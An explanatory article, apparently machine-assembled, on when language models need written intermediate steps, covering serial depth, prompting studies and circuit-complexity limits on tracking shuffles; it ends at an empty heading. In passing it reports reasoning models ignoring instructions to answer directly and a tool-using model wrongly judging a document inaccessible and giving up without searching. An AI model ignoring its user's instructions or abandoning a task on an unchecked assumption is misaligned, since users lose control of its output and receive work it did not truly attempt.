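# Guessing the Result of a Long Process or Carrying It Out: When AI Models Need Intermediate Steps

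## What it means to guess a result instead of working it out

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it continues with an answer. It can answer straight away, which researchers call a direct answer, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Most of today's leading models are reasoning models, which are trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Those steps take time and money, so it is useful to know when a model could skip them without losing anything.

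In a shell game, for example, five identical cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 3. Someone then makes ten swaps: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 2 with 5, 4 with 5, 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 3 with 4, 1 with 2, 4 with 5, 2 with 3. One way to find the ball is to write down its position after every swap: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one swap, and the last entry is the answer. The other way is to look over the list of swaps and answer "1" without tracking the ball.

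Cohen and Mooney (2025), in *MET-Bench*, gave language models an easier version, with three cups and ten swaps described in text. When asked for the final position directly, GPT-4.1 was right 32.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.4%, close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, with answers but no steps, made no real difference. Asking the models to think step by step raised their scores to 99.8% and 100%. Both models date from 2025, and the study tested newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, only with reasoning switched on, so these figures don't establish how well the newest models do when they answer directly.

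### What happens between the question and the answer

Before a model can process a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to mix information from earlier positions into the list at each position, then runs a further calculation on each list separately. The numbers the layers produce are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks the next token.

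A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. As Boman (2026) describes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, the system then adds that token to the end of the token history, and the next forward pass runs on the longer history. A model can therefore use the steps it has already written, because they are now part of its input.

Within a single pass, each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so results move only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose that by layer 40 the activations hold the ball's position after the sixth swap. Layers 41 and up can use that result, but layer 5 can't, because it has already run and no connection leads back to it. Moving to another position in the text doesn't help, since attention in layer 41 uses what layer 40 produced at earlier positions, and the result still reaches only later layers.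 Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) conclude in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, the chain of thought is the only route from later layers to earlier ones. Once the model has written "2", that token enters the next pass at layer 1, and every layer is available again for the seventh swap.

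### Counting the stages

Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. A forward pass does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but its serial depth is small and fixed. If each layer counts as one stage, a model with 60 layers has 60 stages in each forward pass.

| Tokens written before the answer | Forward passes, including the one for the answer | Stages in a row, at most |
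|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 11 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 60,060 |

These are upper limits, and a model may leave most of its stages unused. A written token also carries only about 17 bits down to layer 1 if the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, but that is often enough. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as a state that has to contain only what the next round of computation needs, which for the shell game is one digit.

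The chance-level scores in the table more likely reflect what the models had learned than too few layers. Ten swaps need at most ten updates in a row, and a 60-layer model could in principle make one update per layer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the layer counts of the models that scored at chance, but a large model with fewer than ten layers would be very unusual. Boman warns against confusing what an architecture could compute with what a trained model does. Depth does become a hard limit when the process is long enough, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes that argument formally.

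A layer is a rough unit because it combines many smaller operations. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, adding a thousand takes ten, and a layer contains several such sums. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these elementary rounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They find at most 4,490 rounds for the version with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and at most 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth by this count. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They find that it closely follows the layer count across most open models and has grown slowly in recent years.

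Some models run the same layers more than once, so each run has to be counted. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice for 44 stages, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times for 192. In September, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also reuses its layers. Raschka thinks this is likely, though OpenAI had not confirmed it when he wrote. The company's chief scientist said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A factor of two is small compared with the effect of writing out intermediate steps. Running the 60-layer model's layers twice would give it 120 stages for a direct answer, while writing 1,000 tokens gives it 60,060.

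### Four ways to be right at once

When a model names the correct cup immediately, several quite different things may have happened.

The model may have remembered the answer because this puzzle was in its training data. That is almost impossible for the five-cup game with randomly chosen swaps. There are ten possible pairs to swap, so there are 10<sup>10</sup> sequences of ten swaps, and with five starting positions that makes 50 billion puzzles. Every further swap multiplies the number by ten. Remembering is more likely for famous puzzles and exam questions that have been copied many times.

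The model may have used a rule of thumb that is often right, such as "the ball is where it started." With five cups and random swaps, that rule is right 60% of the time after one swap, 40% after two, 30% after three, and barely above the 20% expected from blind guessing after ten. Rules of thumb can score very well on a careless test. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) examined a set of shell-game videos on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%. Some of the videos had see-through cups or cups that could be told apart, and some had no swaps. On the 65 videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, the score was 31%, slightly below chance.

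*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, describes a similar case in arithmetic, where models treated the order of operations as irrelevant even when it mattered. They did well on problems written to a fixed template, but their performance fell sharply when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

A third possibility is a shorter exact method. Liu and Lee point out that with only two cups, every swap moves the ball to the other cup, so the ball's final position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A more familiar example is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100, where 100 × 101 / 2 gives 5,050 without adding them one by one. Such a method always gives the right answer, but it exists only for problems with the right structure, and the model must have learned it.

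Or the model may have carried out the same steps silently, in its activations, which is called latent reasoning. Pan and colleagues collect evidence that this happens with short chains of facts. Early layers work out the intermediate fact, and later layers use it to reach the answer. They name the number of layers as the main limit on latent reasoning. Training can get the model to do more steps silently, but Sheffield and colleagues note that folding several written steps into one forward pass doesn't make the pass any deeper. The 60-layer model has to fit the extra steps into the same 60 stages.

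A model that uses memory, a rule of thumb or a shorter method skips the process, while one that works silently carries out the steps without writing them down. All four look the same from outside because the only output is a correct answer. Boman argues that telling them apart takes controlled comparisons and measurements inside the network. One comparison he proposes puts different text before the final answer: the model's own steps, correct steps from elsewhere, steps with one small error, or irrelevant text of the same length. If one wrong entry in the list of positions changes which cup the model names at the end, the model was using the list.

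### What a guess would have to do to replace the steps

A guess should count as a substitute for the process only if, at a minimum, it is as accurate as carrying out the steps, not just right a few times. On the three-cup game, the direct answers of 2025 were more than 60 percentage points less accurate than answers worked out step by step.

The accuracy should also hold on new inputs, where memorized answers don't help, and on longer ones, where most rules of thumb fail. Silent working fails too once the steps outnumber the stages. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) runs such a test with five identical cups, training models on games of up to 16 swaps and then testing them on longer ones. A shorter exact method should pass, provided the model has learned the method and not an imitation that only works up to 16 swaps.

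Anyone who relies on the guesses also needs to know how often they fail, and preferably on which inputs. A guess that is right nine times in ten may be fine for a single question, but if a longer task needs twenty such guesses to all be correct, and the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%.

Last, guessing has to take less computation in total, including training and checking. One forward pass takes less than eleven, but making that one pass good enough may have required a lot of extra training, which is only worthwhile with heavy use. For certain problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it (anyone can multiply two proposed factors of a large number), so guessing and checking may work very well. In the shell game, the obvious way to check the final cup is to go through the swaps, which is the work the guess was meant to avoid.

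A guess, such as a bare "1", also leaves no steps to check. If the written list has a 3 after the sixth swap where it should have a 2, a reader can find the mistake and see that everything after it is suspect. Levy and colleagues stress that different computations can produce the same written state, so although a reader can check every entry, even a fully correct list may not describe how the model arrived at it.

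### How researchers obtain a direct answer

Models that have learned to explain their answers tend to do so unless something stops them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, describes a way to prevent this on mathematics problems. His prompt told the model to answer immediately: "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Before the question, he gave ten example problems with only their answers, to set the pattern. With Anthropic's models he also pre-filled the reply, starting it with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue from there. Other companies' models did not allow this, so he put the word at the end of the question instead. With a reasoning model, the experimenter must also switch the reasoning off or, if that isn't possible, insert a reasoning section that is already closed.

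Even then, the answer may not come from a single pass. A number like 48,317 usually takes more than one token, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the earlier tokens act as a small amount of written working. The number of a cup avoids this problem because it is only one token.

Contamination is harder to rule out. It means that the test problems, perhaps with their solutions, were in the training data, so the test measures memory. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80–90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets, and that its success was unrelated to their difficulty. The lack of a link to difficulty is a sign of contamination, since a model that was computing its answers should fail more often on harder problems. On a set of 907 problems he put together, mostly easy ones and many from obscure sources, the same model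 got 45% and did worse as difficulty rose. He doesn't claim that the new set is entirely free of contamination.

Hidden working spoils the test in the opposite way, because the model takes intermediate steps that the experimenter doesn't see. A commercial service may let a model reason out of sight and return only the last line, and a score from such a service doesn't measure how well the model answers directly. Filler tokens are a milder case. These are meaningless tokens placed before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and Greenblatt found that they help several recent models. The experimenter chose them in advance, so they record no intermediate result and don't add to the 60 stages. They do give each layer more positions at which to compute in parallel, so two direct-answer scores are comparable only if both prompts gave the model the same number of extra positions.

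## What prompting experiments show about when steps help

A similar gap to the one Cohen and Mooney measured on the three-cup game had appeared earlier in school arithmetic. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 8,500 word problems that take a few steps of simple calculation, and named the set GSM8K. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they trained a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on written-out solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained the model to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

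In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got a similar effect without any training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, either with answers only or with the working as well. Given only answers, a model replied "27" to a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Given the working too, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and reached the correct answer, 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, including the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On problems that need a single operation, it raised scores very little or lowered them. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters didn't benefit, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

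The same team tested which part of the working mattered. In one variant, the model wrote only a row of filler dots as long as the required equation. Unlike several recent models Greenblatt tested, these older ones scored about the same with the dots as without. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, so the examples were not just reminding the model of relevant knowledge. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K.

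Kojima and colleagues then showed, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), that the worked examples weren't needed. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final number. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that need more than one operation, a GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase contains no information about arithmetic, so the model could already do the steps but didn't write them unless the prompt led it to.

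Models can answer some questions fairly well without intermediate steps, even when the questions seem to need them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used problems with a tempting wrong answer, like the one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Writing out steps helped ChatGPT models avoid the tempting answer, but they still solved the great majority of the problems when the prompt demanded the shortest possible answer.

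### Gains by type of task

By 2024 people were asking for steps on all kinds of questions. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether this helped. Of the 4,642 papers from three conferences that year, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice. The researchers searched those for experiments that ran the same model on the same dataset with and without steps, leaving out systems that used outside tools or combined several attempts. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one with steps and the best one without, so that a badly worded direct prompt wouldn't inflate the gain. This gave 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers.

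On average, intermediate steps raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Steps also use more computation, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

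Published results may lean towards success stories, so the team's own tests are a useful check. They ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and these are the average scores, in percent, with no examples in the prompt:

| Type of question | Direct answer | With steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
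| Reasoning in everyday language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The figure for mathematics is, if anything, too low, because it includes GPQA. On this four-option test of graduate-level science, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without steps. On GSM8K alone, steps raised GPT-4o's score from 58.8% to 95.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 18.5% to 85.4%. Llama 3.1 8B is far below the size at which Wei and colleagues first saw a benefit.

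Some tasks outside mathematics and logic were exceptions. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts (for example, would a pear sink in water?), 10 of the 14 models showed a reliable gain.

The 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions was closely related to calculation. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions on subjects from medicine to elementary mathematics. The best predictor Sprague and colleagues found of when steps help on these questions was an equals sign in either the question or the model's written steps. Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.9 points on MMLU, 1.8 of them from the tenth of questions with an equals sign. On MMLU Pro, a harder version, GPT-4o gained 17.7 points, 17.1 of them from the 44% of questions with the sign.

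These are the most striking cases, though. On the original MMLU, questions with an equals sign account for 58% of GPT-4o's gain, 29% of Mistral 7B's and only 10% of Llama 2 7B's. Because the sign may appear only in the written steps, users can't always rely on it to decide in advance whether to ask for them.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a word problem involves planning what to calculate and then carrying out the plan. Suppose Courtney says there were 48 people somewhere, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to find the number that gives 48 when multiplied by 1.2. Carrying it out means dividing 48 by 1.2, which gives 40.

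To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a short Python program. Then either the model named the result at once, or it worked through the program in writing, or a computer ran the program. They used GSM8K and a version of it with larger numbers. Llama 3.1 70B got these scores, in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 |
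| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 |
| Plan, then Python | 94.4 | 68.0 |

Writing the whole program before answering raised the model's score by only about three points. Working through the program in writing raised it by another 52 points on the ordinary problems. A program lists the operations but not their results, so a model that answers right after writing one still has to do all the arithmetic in its activations.

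This also suggests another possible reason the equation-only test from 2022 failed on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues thought the stories were too hard to turn directly into an equation. But even with a correct equation, the model would have had to evaluate it in one step, which the later models couldn't reliably do.

The split is much less clear in formal logic. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions in English, the same model scored 69.5% when answering directly, 72.4% with steps and 70.0% with an automatic solver. The solver didn't help more partly because about a sixth of the programs the model wrote for it didn't work.

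With larger numbers, the computer scores about 18 points higher than the written steps, so the model must be making mistakes in the steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) examines such mistakes using a simple code that moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. GPT-4 decoded nothing for most shifts when it answered directly, and got 32% right on average when it worked letter by letter. Its steps were nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers, so it could follow the procedure.

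GPT-4 made more errors the further it had to shift each letter, as expected if every small move carries some risk of error. But it also did much better when the decoded text was a common word such as "mariner" than when it was a nonsense string, and it did unusually well at a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. Each written step comes from a forward pass, so familiarity can influence it just as it influences a direct answer.

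### Facts that never appear together

The difficulty of long calculations explains why steps help with arithmetic, but not why models need them for some simple questions and not for others. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace this difference to the training data. Their example is the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen often, from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate, while a direct answer requires a connection from France to the climate of Paris that the model may never have seen.

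The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Take three yes-or-no facts:

- A: it rained in the hills overnight.
- B: the river is high.
- C: the ferry stays in port.

Rain affects the ferry only through the river. The model has learned from weather reports, which cover rain and the river, and from harbour logs, which cover the river and the ferry, but it has never seen a text that covers both rain and the ferry. In the reports, the river is high after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones. In the logs, the ferry stays in port on 80% of days with a high river and 10% of other days.

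Now someone tells the model that it rained and asks about the ferry. The correct calculation goes through both possible states of the river:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

After a dry night the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. So the rain matters a great deal.

A direct guess misses this. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for chains of this kind, an idealised learner that assumes equal probabilities where it has no data answers 50% for a pair it has never seen together. The networks they trained tended to answer with how often the target fact is true overall, which is 48.5% for the ferry if it rains every other night. Either way, the model gives the same answer after rain as after a dry night.

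If the model writes a line about the river first, nine times in ten it will write "high" and then put the chance for the ferry at 80%. Otherwise it will write "not high" and put the chance at 10%. The average is the correct 73%, but every single chain of thought gives a wrong figure, and one in ten is further from 73% than the direct guess of 48.5%. The expected squared error is 0.044 for one chain and 0.060 for the direct guess. Averaging ten chains reduces it to about 0.004.

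The direct guess is bad because nothing in training pushed the model to connect A with C. The model has plenty of layers to do a calculation this short in one forward pass.

Prystawski and colleagues tested when intermediate steps help by training small transformers from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables. Certain pairs of variables never appeared together in the training data. When each training sample covered only variables that closely influence one another, writing out intermediate variables made estimates for the separated pairs much more accurate. For pairs that had appeared together in these samples, direct guesses were almost perfect. The networks found useful intermediate variables by themselves, and irrelevant ones did not help. When each sample covered nearly all the variables, the steps did not substantially improve accuracy.

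The experiments used tiny worlds, not ordinary text, but they suggest a reason for the pattern in the table of task types. People often mention everyday facts together, so a model has seen the direct link between them many times. It is unlikely to have seen the product of two particular five-digit numbers, because hardly anyone has written it down.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, describe the same benefit more generally and add a drawback. Suppose a model has learned one-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition, but has never seen a problem like 7 × 26. It can still solve the problem using steps it has learned: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, 140 + 42 = 182. The researchers prove that the expected error of the final answer is at most the sum of two parts. One is the error the model makes on the correct last step,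 here 140 + 42. The other comes from reaching the wrong last step. If the model writes 7 × 6 = 48, its last step becomes 140 + 48, which gives 188 even if it adds correctly.

This second part can stay limited, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, according to how strongly each question depends on earlier answers. The trade is worthwhile only if the written solution is more accurate than a direct answer. As a rough calculation, if a problem takes ten steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, then the written solution is right about 90% of the time. That is better than a direct answer that is right 40% of the time, but worse than one that is right 95% of the time.

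### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

Psychologists know of several tasks that people do worse when they have to put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models, and the models did clearly worse on three of them when they used steps.

One of the three uses an artificial grammar, a small network of points joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a letter, and every path from the start to the end spells a valid string. The model gets 15 valid strings and has to classify a new one as valid or invalid. In one case the examples were FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, DZGBDMR, DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, FDXDC, FDMUXDC, DGUMQR, FDQXDC, DGBDC, FDMQQR, DGQQR, DZZGR, DGQQUC and FDMUMR, and the new string was DGBDQC.

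The string is valid, which is plausible because all its pairs of neighbouring letters (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occur in the examples. If its fourth letter were X, it would contain BX and XQ, which don't occur there. The invalid strings in the test differ from valid ones by a single letter, so pairs missing from the examples are a good clue that a string is invalid.

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, its response began with the claim that all the examples have seven letters, though nine of the fifteen are shorter. It then listed certain letters as possible in each position, found that all six letters of DGBDQC were on its lists, and rejected the string because it had no seventh letter.

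On 4,400 such questions, GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered yes or no immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would score about 50%. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7% when it reasoned first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't fall. The paper reports a drop of 36.3 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, but this is measured against GPT-4o's direct answers, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of letters in its reasoning raised its score only to 68.4%.

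Another task was to find a person's face among five candidates. All five matched the same description of age, hair, eyes and other features, so words were nearly useless for telling them apart. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% when it wrote out intermediate steps.

In the third task, the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, in up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and the number plate identified each one. When GPT-4o answered directly, it needed 2.9 passes on average to get every label right. When it reasoned first, it needed 12.5 and often never got every label right, because it kept applying the rule that works for eight vehicles even though all the correct labels were already in its context.

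In these tasks, the prompt already contains the information the model needs, and the model writes a worse version of it: a false rule about length, a description that fits everyone, or a rule with exceptions. A written step helps if it is a correct intermediate result. The vehicle task supports this explanation, because reasoning did as well as answering directly once the prompt included a firm instruction to match number plates.

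The other three tasks show that human weaknesses are only a rough guide to when steps help a model. People choose badly between flats when they deliberate over dozens of features, probably because they can't keep them all in mind. A model has the whole list in its context, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the easiest version of the task rose from 81% to 95% when it used steps.

Big drops also seem to be rare on ordinary tests. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from the results that Sprague and colleagues gathered, and none showed an average drop as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' own experiments.

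### Models that already reason by default

By 2025, asking models to work in steps was becoming less useful. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 hard science questions. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. Among models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised the average score by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o-mini's 4.4% gain could have been chance. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 3.3%. The reasoning models also took 20–80% longer to reply when asked for steps.

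In the repeated trials, the number of questions Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2% when it worked step by step. An average score hides this drop because steps can help with some hard questions while causing occasional mistakes on easy ones that the model would otherwise have got right every time. The drop matters to anyone who needs the same correct answer on every run.

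The phrase adds so little to a reasoning model because the model reasons in steps with or without it. Telling such a model to answer directly may remove only the explanation the user sees, not the reasoning that comes before it. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with o1-preview because they couldn't switch off its reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites cases in which models ignored an instruction to answer directly and kept reasoning. If a model has already written 5,000 tokens of reasoning, another 200 add only 4% to the number of forward passes.

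Even ordinary chat models often write a few steps without being asked. Meincke and colleagues saw this when they gave no instruction, so these models get part of the benefit of steps by default and lose it when told to give only the answer.

A better test is to switch the reasoning of a single model on and off. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) did this with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, estimating at each step how likely the model was to end up with the right answer. With reasoning on, the share of responses that had a high chance of success from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61%. Almost all of the increase came at the expense of responses that had never had a good chance, and not from responses that started badly and recovered. This doesn't mean that Qwen3 could have skipped the steps, because the estimate at the first step already includes the benefit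 of the steps still to come. (Whether models go on writing after they have settled on an answer is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Outside mathematics, comparisons from 2026 gave mixed results. On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped where a literal reading misses what the speaker wants. It hurt on some questions with tricky wording and on some about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

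*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them. Models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a justification. They did better when they had to reason first and match the result to an option afterwards.

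Reasoning can also keep a model from using a better method. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures of a model that can pass work to search and code tools. With reasoning switched on, the model sometimes did a calculation in its chain of thought and confidently gave a wrong result, but with reasoning off, it sent the same calculation to the code tool and got it right. In another case, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it.

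## Tracking a long series of shuffles

Prompting experiments measure what particular models do, and a better-trained model might do more. For one task, theorists have reached conclusions that apply to every transformer, whatever its training. The task extends the shell game from one ball to five cards in a row. The cards are shuffled n times, and the model has to give their final order.

Five digits are enough to describe a shuffle. In the shuffle 23154, the card from place 2 moves to the front, followed by the cards from places 3, 1, 5 and 4. Starting from ABCDE, four shuffles have these results:

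| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 23154 | BCAED |
| 51324 | DBACE |
| 14253 | DCBEA |
| 35412 | BAEDC |

Mathematicians call a shuffle a permutation, and doing several in a row is called composing them. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, and the order of the shuffles matters. If the first two were swapped, the cards would be in the order ACEDB after both shuffles instead of DBACE. Counting how often each shuffle occurs is therefore not enough to find the answer.

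### Circuits that can count

To prove limits on what transformers can compute, theorists study circuits instead. A circuit consists of gates joined by wires. Each gate receives bits (ones and zeros) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, so it measures serial depth.

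One circuit handles only one input length, so a general method for shuffles needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the circuits have to grow as the input gets longer. In the two classes that matter here, circuit size can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n<sup>2</sup>.

- In NC<sup>1</sup>, each gate has at most two inputs, and the depth can grow in proportion to log n. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels.
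- In TC<sup>0</sup>, the depth stays the same however long the input gets. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

Majority gates let a circuit count. In the shell game with two cups, a few levels are enough to count a million swaps and tell whether the number is odd. NC<sup>1</sup> circuits can simulate a majority gate with a tree of small gates, so they can do everything that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can. No one knows whether they can do more.

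Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, as long as the number of bits in each internal value grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the prompt length. They break each layer into sums, products and divisions, which fixed-depth circuits that can count are able to compute. A fixed number of layers therefore adds up to a fixed depth, and a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

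The limit arises because transformers process all positions in parallel, which is also what lets companies train them at a huge scale. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any other equally parallel design to have a similar limit. The limit is stricter if the number of bits doesn't grow at all. Li and colleagues prove that such a transformer can't tell odd from even on long enough inputs, though they note that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for this on inputs as short as those in their experiments.

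### Why five cards make the difference

David Barrington proved in 1986 that shuffles of five cards can simulate any NC<sup>1</sup> circuit. His method uses a pattern of four shuffles: do a, do b, undo a, undo b. Let a be 23451, which moves the front card to the back, and let b be 31524. The cards go from ABCDE to BCDEA, then DBACE, then EDBAC, and end at DAECB. If both steps involving a are left out, doing and undoing b returns the cards to ABCDE. The same happens if both steps involving b are left out. The pattern works as an AND gate because the cards end up in a new order only when both a and b are included.

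The combined shuffle moves all five cards in a single loop, as a and b do, so it can be used to build another AND. One more fixed shuffle at the end swaps yes and no, which gives a NOT gate, and AND and NOT gates are enough to build any circuit. Each level of gates makes the list of shuffles about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log<sub>2</sub> n becomes a list of roughly n<sup>2</sup> shuffles. The method fails with only four cards because nesting the pattern three levels deep always returns the cards to their starting order.

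A fixed-depth circuit that could track five-card shuffles on lists of any length could therefore solve every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two classes would be the same. Li and colleagues conclude that if the classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can give the right order in one forward pass for lists of every length.

### An unproved assumption

Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but as of early December 2026 this still appears to be unproved. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (November 2026) also describes the separation as unproved.

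Theorists can prove only weak lower bounds for these circuits. To decide whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit of depth d needs at least about n<sup>1 + 1/2.41<sup>d</sup></sup> wires. For a million bits and a depth of five, that is about 1.2 million wires (ignoring constant factors), barely more than one per bit. According to *TC0 wires*, the same kind of bound would separate the classes if it held for a problem as hard as shuffling and if 2.41 could be replaced by any constant above 1.

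This could change quickly. On 24 November, Anthropic released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought result about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials need. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson was more optimistic in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) and felt that even a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous separation, was not far off.

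The experts' belief that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ is also not a safe substitute for a proof. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, and OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are equal, some family of fixed-depth circuits could track shuffles of any length, and this argument for written steps would fail.

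### What written steps add

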